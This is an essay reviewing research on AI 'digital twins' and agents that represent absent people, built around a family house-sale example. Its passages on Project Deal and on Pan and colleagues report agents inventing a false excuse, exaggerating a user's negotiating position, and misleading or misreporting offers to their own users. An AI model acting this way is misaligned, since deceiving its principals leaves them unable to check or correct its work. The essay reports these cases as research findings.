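|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Giving the model five hundred of the person's answers raised accuracy by little more than 0.01 compared with giving it no information about the person. It more than doubled the correlation between the twin's answers and the person's, but the correlation was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the one between height and intelligence. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

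Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel over their lives, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A model that has only their demographics answers 3 for both and is one point off each time. A model with their full records might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but correctly shows that the second person feels less in control.

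The study groups the twins' errors into five distortions. The main one is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. The twins also tended to stereotype, relying on demographics even when much richer information was available. Representation bias made them more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also had ideological biases, such as expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts did.

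The last distortion, hyper-rationality, made the twins better informed and more logical than real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found an extreme case with a vaccine dilemma that psychologists use to study reluctance to cause harm by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins built on five different models refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time.

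Hyper-rationality could be especially harmful to Mara. People sometimes turn down a good price for a family home because they can't bear to see strangers in their mother's kitchen. A twin of Mara given all twelve emails might still accept the offer.

### The part that belongs to one person and one question

The twins may predict poorly because people answer inconsistently. If Mara might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday, no model could predict her answers well. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by separating each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. They then used questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, to measure how much of the deviation lasted.

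About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable, and the other 39% was noise that no model could have predicted. Of the 61 percentage points, 6 come from some people giving higher answers than others to almost everything. The other 55 are specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it. Noise therefore explains only some of the model's failure, because most of the variance it missed was stable.

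Ahn and colleagues also compared models with a method that ignores the individual and predicts the average of other people's answers. This method beat the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of a hundred. The models' small ability to tell people apart almost vanished when the researchers swapped predictions between participants, which shows that the models did use some personal information. But they used too little to make up for their errors about what people in general would say.

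That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, and nobody has surveyed other heirs about Friday's offer. A model can attempt a question that no survey has covered. But nobody can then check whether its answer reflects Mara or the average heir, and the evidence suggests it more likely reflects the average heir.

The question-specific part is also why a general description of someone is so limited. Knowing that Mara is organised, sociable and careful with money gives little idea of how she feels about one kitchen. Her email about the kitchen and her complaint about the roof are much more useful because they concern the house itself.

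### Does more personal data help?

Kinzinger and Hartmann got a more hopeful result with their own twins, which they built from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They used 500 participants and 949 questions about work, housing, family, health, income and migration. They held back 183 questions for testing and gave three fairly small open models increasing amounts of the rest. The best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 65 to 66% for one of the models when it had no personal data. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in the American studies.

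More data about a person helped most on questions where a model representing them in their absence would need it. On the third of questions that were hardest to answer without personal information, adding the rest of the person's data to basic demographics improved that model's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The gain was 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the person usually gave the most common answer.

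All three models were also more accurate with the participants' original questions and answers than with a written summary of them. One woman had chosen the lowest of six points for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. If Daniel pastes in Mara's emails, the model can use her own words to judge how strongly she feels, which it couldn't do if he described them.

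Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found much less benefit. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. More text did not reliably reduce the error. On openness, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large earlier sample of the population. But GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Two small models did slightly better on average without the posts than GPT-4 did with them.

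Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true personality scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. GPT-4 did this well for some traits, but the smaller models' answers often drifted towards the middle. So a model can have the right information about an unusual person and still answer as a more typical person would. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably follow an explicit profile better, but they would still have to work out the profile from the posts.

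### Why the studies disagree

These results seem contradictory because the studies measured different things. The clearest example is a pair of studies of the same twins, both co-authored by Olivier Toubia. In the first, Toubia and his colleagues reported a relative agreement of 88%. In the second, Peng's group found a correlation of 0.20 when the twins faced new questions. A model can score well on agreement by staying close to the average answer, but that doesn't raise its correlation across people. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first study's test, they found that predicting the average answer for everyone would have scored 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

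Researchers also calculate correlation in two ways. Peng and colleagues compared many people on one question, while Park and colleagues compared one person's answers across many questions, which gives much higher figures. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that people should be honest than that taxes should double, so a model that predicts answers only from each statement's popularity will seem to match each person closely. Zhang and Ma calculated both correlations for the same twins and found that they were mostly below 0.30 across people but medium to large within one person.

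Kinzinger and Hartmann did measure correlation across people, so the German results also differ for another reason. They suggest that each question in the household panel gives more information about the individual. The design of the test probably matters too. They split one survey at random, so many of the test questions were about the same job, home and family as the questions the model had already seen. Peng's group asked people about things that their earlier answers barely covered. Zhang and Ma found that the information most relevant to a trait predicted people's answers about it nearly as well as all the information the researchers had on them.

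Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered roughly a quarter of what was stable and specific to the question. On 29 other questions, it recovered less than a hundredth. They could not tell whether the personal records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. However, a simple statistical method that learned from other participants' answers recovered almost three times as much from the same records, so the model probably missed some of the information in them.

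The most useful distinction for Daniel is between what Mara has written about and what she hasn't. The model has fairly good evidence that she wants to talk before he decides, because she said so. It has some evidence about her attachment to the kitchen but almost none about the price she would accept, and nine more emails about her work on the ship would not change that. The model should give Daniel a separate level of confidence for each, because a single figure for how well it "knows" Mara would hide these differences.

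An AI model should also be wary of relying on the dates of the emails to predict what the person would say. Zhang and Ma told models when during the Covid pandemic an answer was given and what had just happened in the news. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but their predictions hardly improved.

### Sounding like someone

A twin can also seem accurate because it sounds like the person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Alan Turing's imitation game in which people try to recognise somebody they know. A judge exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with the real person and an impersonator, then decides which is which. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't just ask about birthdays. When friends impersonated each other, judges picked the right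 person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The researchers then built a system to impersonate one of themselves. It could search about 434,000 messages from ten years of his conversations, and it had his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the system over a human friend who was imitating him. When the system played against the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, and a test on one person is weak evidence of how well such a system would imitate anyone else.

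The mistakes are more informative than the scores. The system used his favourite emojis too often and opened three messages with the same "Yo bruh". When a friend called him incompetent, the system did not object, and the friend noticed that the real man "would've pushed back". In another game, the author mentioned a trip to New Orleans he had taken with the judge, and the system did not respond to this. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their instruction to stay on topic may have caused some of these mistakes.

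The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and newer ones would presumably use fewer emojis. But the lack of disagreement is a serious fault in a representative. If Daniel tells a simulated Mara that she is being sentimental, and she cheerfully moves on to the price, the simulation has copied his sister's vocabulary but left out her objections. A convincing style would make this worse, because he would have less reason to doubt the answer. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test in which impersonations that failed with acquaintances worked far better on strangers, so the buyer's estate agent would be easier to fool than Daniel.

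### Predicting a group

When a user asks a model to speak for a group, two further errors become likely, which Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson describe in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). Writers seldom state their identity in what they post online, so a model answering as a blind person will draw on what sighted people write about blindness as well as what blind people write, and may portray the group as outsiders see it. Training also rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over its range of answers. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both errors in tests of four models, with 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities.

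Later work supports the concern that models' answers vary too little, with exceptions. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the models' answers to a typical question had 49% to 63% of the spread of people's answers. In the fourth, a political survey, the spread was almost the same as people's. Answers from two of Kinzinger and Hartmann's three models also varied about as much as the real Germans' answers, or slightly more.

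Training can restore the spread of a model's answers while making it worse at predicting individuals. Peng's group trained a model further on people's earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure. The training also made the model worse at predicting which person would give which answer. If a manager used such a model to simulate fourteen night-shift workers, it might produce a realistic mix of opinions but have the parents who need fixed nights for childcare ask for rotation. The manager would have no way of knowing that the model had given the opinions to the wrong people.

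Peng's twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, and the night workers may also belong to these groups. A model could warn the manager that its predictions may be less accurate for them, but it could not correct the errors without hearing from the workers.

A simulation is more defensible if the manager wants only an average, since errors about individuals can partly cancel out. But Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all their twins' answers was about as reliable as the average from ten real people, and the manager has already heard from nine of the fourteen.

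## Taking part in a decision as someone's representative

The fidelity studies compare a model's answers with a person's answers, one question at a time. In a meeting, other people also respond to what a representative says, and the group then makes a decision. A simulated night worker might say things the real worker would not have said and still win the night shift the result the real worker would have won, or sound exactly like the real worker and fail to win it. It is therefore unclear whether a representative has to reproduce what the person would have said or the decision the group would have made with the person there.

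### The same words or the same result

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the result of the decision matters. It begins with the obvious alternative, a digital clone that, in any situation, would say each possible thing with the same probability as the real person.

Cloning is too strict a test of representation, because much of what people say has no effect on the decision. Mara's spelling and jokes could change without affecting whether Daniel sells. If someone could identify the parts of her speech that affect the decision, a stand-in would only have to match those, but usually nobody can identify them in advance.

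Cloning is also too lenient, because small errors add up when people respond to each other. Suppose Mara's stand-in has to speak three times to an undecided aunt. It gets the tone right 95% of the time, and a single mistake loses her support. The stand-in then has only an 86% chance of keeping her support through all three speeches. This objection doesn't apply to an exact clone, which would get the same results as Mara, but people can only build near-copies.

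Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a stand-in by payoffs, which measure how much each participant likes the final decision. A stand-in represents someone well if the group's members get the same payoffs, on average, as they would have with the real person taking part.

In symbols, π describes how the real participants behave, and π′ describes the same group with one or more stand-ins. The decision process τ turns what everyone says into an outcome ω, and g gives the participants' payoffs from that outcome. E is the average over everything that depends on chance, and L measures the distance between two sets of payoffs. The test is then:

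gap(π, π′) = max over τ and g of L( E[g(ω) | π, τ], E[g(ω) | π′, τ] )

The researchers choose a set of decision processes and payoffs, then score the stand-in on the combination where it does worst. They call this score "representativity", although a larger number means worse representation and zero is perfect. They also prove that every exact clone passes the test, and that other stand-ins can pass too when some features of speech don't affect the payoffs.

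### Three owners and a vote

To see how the test works, suppose the house belongs to Daniel, Mara and their aunt, and they decide by majority vote whether to sell on Friday or wait. Daniel votes to sell. Mara would vote to wait 90% of the time, but the model voting in her place votes to wait only 60% of the time. Her payoff is 1 if they wait and 0 if they sell.

| How the aunt votes | Mara's average payoff if she votes | Her average payoff if the model votes | Gap |
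|---|---|---|---|
| Always to sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To wait, half the time | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Always to wait | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but if the aunt always votes to sell, it counts as a perfect representative, as would one that voted by coin flip. Taking the maximum gap over several decision processes guards against this. Under a rule that let any one owner delay the sale, Mara's vote would decide the outcome whenever her aunt voted to sell, and the gap in the first row would rise from 0 to 0.30.

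A losing vote can also affect later decisions. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies voting rules for a series of decisions, some of which give more weight to people who have been losing. Under one of these rules, Perpetual Consensus, the three owners would each start with a weight of 1. If Daniel and the aunt outvoted Mara on the sale, their weights would fall to 0.5 each and hers would rise to 2. She would then win the next disagreement, perhaps over who keeps the kitchen table. If the model wrongly cast her vote for the sale, the house would still be sold, but all three weights would stay at 1 and she could lose the vote on the table too.

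Shah and colleagues found that absences made results less fair under several such rules. When artificial delegates learned the absent voters' preferences and voted on their behalf, most measures of fairness returned to about their levels under full turnout.

Judging by outcomes can penalize a good advocate. If Mara is a poor negotiator, a model that won her better terms than she could have won herself would score worse than one that copied her mistakes. That makes sense for someone simulating a meeting to see how it would go, but few people would want a lawyer to copy their mistakes. The test can also miss what a losing speaker achieves. Mara might be outvoted and still get her objection into the minutes, so that nobody could later say she had agreed. The definition can cover this, but only if whoever sets up the test includes the minutes in the outcome and gives them some value in the payoffs.

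### Replacing one critic or all of them

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on data from an earlier DeepMind project, in which a language model mediated small group discussions in the United Kingdom. The three to five people in each group wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. The mediator drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants did not see one another's opinions or critiques. The dataset covers 1,662 of these episodes and 2,290 participants.

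The researchers fine-tuned two models to write the critiques, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received the question, the participant's opinion, the draft statement and what the participant had written about other questions. Because the participant had already stated a view, the model only had to predict how they would react to the draft. The researchers tested the models on 330 episodes with people and questions that were not in the training data.

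In one episode, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model also agreed with the draft statement and gave the same warning. The smaller one wrote only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances well. A group could mistake that response for a real contribution, although it mentions nothing the participant cared about.

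The researchers then had the mediator write its revised statement again, using the models' critiques in place of one participant's or everyone's. In both cases, participants' estimated payoffs fell significantly with models that had no fine-tuning, but little or not at all with the fine-tuned ones. Another model compared the new statements with those based on real critiques. When one critique was artificial, even the weakest stand-in came within 13% of the best possible score. When all were artificial, the shortfall grew to 30%, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the rest.

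Replacing one person probably did so little harm because, as Jarrett and colleagues observed, the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. The example of the aunt who always votes to sell has the same problem. If the process ignores a dissenter, replacing her with a poor stand-in won't change the outcome, so the stand-in will look like a good one. The formula takes the worst case over many decision processes, but the experiment used only this mediator, so it could not detect such a stand-in.

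The payoffs also came from a model, which had 1 billion parameters and estimated how much each participant would agree with a statement. Nobody asked the participants themselves. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling anything a representative. They built their representatives so that designers could test decision procedures cheaply before using them on people, and they do not advocate deploying the representatives as substitutes for human accountability.

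They also compared the kinds of information a model might receive about a person. As in the studies of digital twins, what participants had written on other questions helped much more than their demographic details. Adding the demographics to their writing made almost no difference.

### Agents that join while their users are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that represent real users on the public platform Habermolt. Each agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns as free text, called its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its memory holds enough information. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals from best to worst. The platform combines the rankings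 by comparing the proposals in pairs, and displays the winner.

The user may not know this is happening. Users can also send their agent into a particular discussion, and the agent first interviews them about the topic.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using a score that is 1 when the software treats two texts as identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably doesn't come from one company's model.

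The comparison is rough because it compares 766 opinions from memory with only 33 from interviews, and users who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Varied opinions can also be wrong, but it is still a bad sign when dozens of people's representatives start their opinions with the same four words. The agents were instructed to admit having no clear position if the memory gave no clear signal, so they did not have to fill the gap with a standard answer.

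Longer user profiles did not help. Agents with longer profiles wrote very slightly more typical opinions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the length of the profile and the similarity of the agent's opinion to the others.

An interview is also risky, because its questions can shape the answers. Low and Duys give the example of a discussion about banning social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent then saves whichever leaning its question produced as the parent's view.

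Combining the opinions can remove more of what was individual about them. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had two other models judge the results. Habermolt's method produced the statements that best matched the agents' views, but a single model told to be specific produced the ones a policymaker could most easily use. A statement that everyone can accept tends to be vague. For example, Daniel and Mara could probably both agree that the family should respect their mother's memory, but that wouldn't prevent Daniel from selling on Friday.

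### Who corrects the representative?

Habermolt's users can edit almost everything their agents produce, including memory, opinions and rankings, and the platform then recalculates the result. It also emails them every week about something an agent did that they might disagree with. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one.

Low and Duys came to see this as the hardest part of the project. They point out that people have little reason to check an agent if the discussion won't change anything, so users might correct more when they have a house at stake. But an uncorrected opinion is weak evidence that the user agrees with it, because they may have skimmed it or never opened the email.

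Users made few corrections, and these often softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Some users added a second consideration that the agent had left out, and one wanted simpler language. The platform's prompt had told agents to state a clear claim, avoid hedging and not present both sides, so users may have been restoring qualifications that the prompt had removed. Similarly, a model asked to argue Mara's side firmly can easily turn "I'd rather you didn't decide yet" into "I refuse to sell".

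Asking the agent to fix a mistake did not always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but kept its original conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

When a user does correct the memory, the change affects only what the agent writes from then on. Opinions it has already submitted in similar discussions stay the same unless the user finds and edits each one, which takes more work the more the agent has submitted. The platform also cannot distinguish an agent's misreading of the user from a user's change of mind. If Mara's agent misread her, someone should review every decision that relied on the error. If she has only changed her mind, those decisions were sound when the group made them.

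People may also fail to notice that a view isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants read pairs of AI-written answers and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice, with a prompt to explain why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one. One participant praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

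These people had no stake in the answers, and Mara knows far more about her mother's kitchen than they knew about the texts. But Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people still missed half to two-thirds of the swaps, and in some of those studies the false answers shifted how people intended to vote. A representative's mistake could therefore become the person's opinion if she reads it and takes it for her own.

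Showing Mara a fluent paragraph and asking "Is this your view?" is therefore a poor check. It would be better to ask what she thinks before showing her the model's version, as Choo's team did with its care-planning agent, and then show her where the two differ. She should also see the model's version before Friday if anyone can reach her, because Daniel cannot undo a house sale the way Habermolt can later recalculate a consensus.

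### A market with no time to ask

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which nobody could correct an agent before it closed a deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat program without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

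Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted, and the participants did not know which. In the run that counted, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where half the items cost $12 or less. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals.

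The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small for Anthropic to rule out that clients notice a little. But these participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them. A client normally sees only one result, such as the bike selling for $38, and has nothing to compare it with.

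Two incidents show how a representative can go wrong in ways that prices don't reveal. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste remarkably well from a short interview, but it didn't know that he already had one, which he could easily have told it. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a move to a new home to excuse a late reply. The outing with the dog still took place, so a test of outcomes alone would not detect the false excuse.

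Anthropic notes that it does not think companies should deploy agents this way in the real world.

### What instructions change

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be kind to colleagues, while another wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy, the agent played one who wiped away tears while bargaining for a bike. But aggressive instructions made no significant difference to whether items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

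A much larger experiment found that instructions do affect an agent's influence. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. Another model drafted the group's budget and revised it as the discussion went on. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's preferences when it was told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later and agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence.

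With only 69 participants, Project Deal could have missed effects of this kind. The tasks also differed. A seller can turn down an aggressive offer, whereas a model that summarises a discussion may give more weight to whoever wrote the most. In both experiments, the choice of model affected the result. If the warehouse manager simulates several night workers, the simulated workers should all run on the same model, write at the same length and take turns to speak last. Otherwise, the way the simulation was set up could lead the manager to favour the poor sleepers over the parents.

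Continued contact with the represented person seems to help more than a good initial briefing, though it introduces another problem. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received a written description of a user's preferences with agents that could consult the user, played by another model, during a negotiation. Across 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, users who took part throughout got payouts 13.7% higher on average. A conversation at the start followed by neutral replies produced about half that gain, and neutral replies alone produced none.

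However, agents with a user present also distorted what that user wanted. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable. Such exaggeration rose from 3% of runs to 17%. In 14% of runs, agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

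An absent user can correct only what the agent tells them about, so misreporting makes correction harder. Misreporting also had almost no relationship with payouts, so a good result would not show that the agent had been honest. If a model ever negotiates for Mara while she is at sea, she should receive the actual messages as well as the model's account of them.

### Why a satisfied client is weak evidence

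In Project Deal, people were about equally content with better and worse representation. In a second experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people preferred to speak for themselves even though most thought their agents had represented them accurately. The 746 participants tried three ways of contributing to an AI safety budget. They rated taking part in the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone at 6.1. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part themselves. Some people missed having a say during the discussion, and one felt that the agent "was steamrolled".

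Satisfaction therefore depends partly on whether people feel in control. That feeling has value in itself, but it doesn't show whether the agent represented their views correctly. Simulated clients are even less useful for judging this. When Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policy statements instead of budgets, the simulated people were happy with almost anything, and every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity.

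People can also get worse results when they correct an AI's suggestions, at least by the measures researchers use. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. More people preferred an adviser that suggested offers (44%) than a delegate that traded for them (19%). But only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains, because people with an adviser often changed or ignored its better offers.

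The researchers set each chip's value for each player, so any change that lowered the total counted as a mistake. Outside a game, such a change might not be a mistake. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people seemed to trade by unwritten rules of fairness, which a score based on gains leaves out. If Mara took less money so that a cousin could have the house, a measure based on price would count that as a failure, even though she got exactly what she wanted.

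Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* partly gets around this problem by scoring how an agent works separately from what it achieves. In its tests, agents arranged meetings and bought products for a user. The outcome score is the share of the available value that the agent won. The "due diligence" score measures how often the agent did what a competent representative would have done at that point, such as checking the user's calendar before replying or making a counter-offer before giving in. An agent that accepts the first offer can get a good outcome by luck, but it will score badly on diligence.

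The agents almost always completed the task, but often on poor terms. When buying, GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of cases, while three newer models usually bargained diligently but still paid close to the highest price the user would accept. Explicitly telling the agents to work hard for the user helped, but not enough.

Diligence is the easier of the two to judge in Mara's case, since nobody knows what outcome she would have achieved. Daniel can check tonight whether the model read all twelve emails, gave due weight to her request to talk, asked whether the buyer could wait, and avoided conceding anything in her name. The model could do all of this and still be wrong about what she wants, so she should get the transcript when she comes ashore, even if Daniel was happy with it.

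## Honesty when speaking for another person

An agent in Project Deal invented a house move to excuse a late reply, which most people would call a lie. It is harder to say when a model arguing for Mara is lying to Daniel. He asked for a one-sided case, so he expects the model to leave things out and make points it might not agree with. But he will also learn about his sister from that case, and on Friday he may act on what he learned.

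### Who stands behind a statement

A sincere assertion is a statement the speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. If Daniel asks whether an executor can sign a sale while one of the heirs is away, the model's answer is a sincere assertion, and he should be able to rely on it. A performative assertion is a statement that both speaker and listener understand is not the speaker's own view, such as a line in a school debate. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so it does not treat a requested persuasive essay as a lie.

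An attributed claim is a statement about what someone else thinks, wants or has said. It is either true or false, whether it appears in a sober report or a passionate speech. Because Daniel asked for advocacy, he should interpret the model's enthusiasm differently, but his request doesn't change what his sister wants.

Courtrooms depend on the same distinction between arguing for someone and making factual claims on their behalf. When a defence lawyer tells a jury that the defendant deserves to go home, the jurors don't take this as the lawyer's private opinion. American professional rules forbid lawyers from telling a jury that they personally believe in their client's cause. But if the lawyer says that the defendant was in Denver on the night of the murder, the jurors expect evidence that he was there.

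### Five sentences about Mara

"The house should be kept" is the safest thing the model can say for Mara, because Daniel knows he asked for her side of the argument and can judge the reasons without trusting the model. The sentence becomes a sincere assertion only if he steps out of the exercise and asks what the model really thinks. The reasons still have to be honest. His request for advocacy does not excuse the model if it makes up a claim that prices in the street are rising.

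"Mara wants to keep it" is a claim about her state of mind that is stronger than her emails support, although it sounds like the same argument. She could have written everything she did about the kitchen, asked to talk first, and still be willing to sell. Daniel may allow for some exaggeration, but he can't tell from the sentence how much of it came from his sister.

"I, Mara, want to keep it" makes the same claim and also implies that Mara chose the words. That may be harmless if Daniel is rehearsing a difficult phone call and knows the model is making up her lines. It is riskier if he copies the text into a message to their aunt, who can't tell from the sentence that a model wrote it.

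"Mara told me she would never sell" is false in two ways. Mara did not write this in any of the twelve emails, and she has never told the model anything. Even if she had written "never sell" in one email, the phrase "told me" would suggest a private conversation that Daniel didn't know about. He might give that more weight than the messages he has already read.

"She would be heartbroken" is the hardest statement to classify. It is a prediction about Mara's feelings that Daniel can hardly check, and it is the sentence most likely to stop him signing, although people use "heartbroken" loosely and he may hear it that way. The model could honestly achieve much of the same effect by quoting what she wrote about the kitchen and adding that a sale in her absence might hurt her badly.

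A role excuses the first sentence more easily than the others because Daniel can assess an argument for himself, but he needs evidence to know what Mara thinks. A false claim is less likely to fool him because he is an adult, has the emails, and knows that advocates exaggerate. But he has to guess how much to discount, and he will probably discount everything. If the model has told him that Mara would never sell and would be heartbroken, he may also dismiss her best point, the request she actually made that they talk first.

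### Christopher Pelkey's statement

An American court has ruled on a statement much like "I, Mara, want to keep it". In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing in 2025. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* describes the video that came last, in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the court. The likeness began by saying it was a version of him "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile.

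Pelkey's AI-generated likeness spoke to Horcasitas directly, said that it believed in forgiveness, and suggested that the two men could have been friends in another life. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that she was open about intending to sway the judge and thinks victims' families should have every opportunity to convey who a person was.

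The judge, Todd Lang, said from the bench that he loved the AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), he added that it felt "genuine" and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years, the maximum and more than the prosecution had requested.

OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) quotes Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who studies AI in legal cases. She saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video, because the audience was a judge and not a jury, and the family had not submitted it as evidence.

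Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was no different from others shown at such hearings and that it clearly credited Pelkey's sister, Wales (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they were consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read aloud in court.

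On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, and the court found one. It described the video as a depiction of the victim's thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". It said the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and the man's own voice. The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

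The court also considered the disclosure at the start of the video. The likeness later called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was, and the judges concluded, "No disclaimer could cure that error." In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, technology lawyer Brown (2026) explains that the opening told the judge the images and voice were artificial, but the video still presented the sister's words as coming directly from the victim.

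Judge Lang's remarks show that this can matter in practice. He knew he was watching an AI likeness but still spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact about Pelkey. Wales objects that a soundbite misrepresents Lang, who by her account spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. The appeal court could not say exactly how the video affected the sentence. A plea for forgiveness seems unlikely to have lengthened the term, though it may have made Pelkey more sympathetic.

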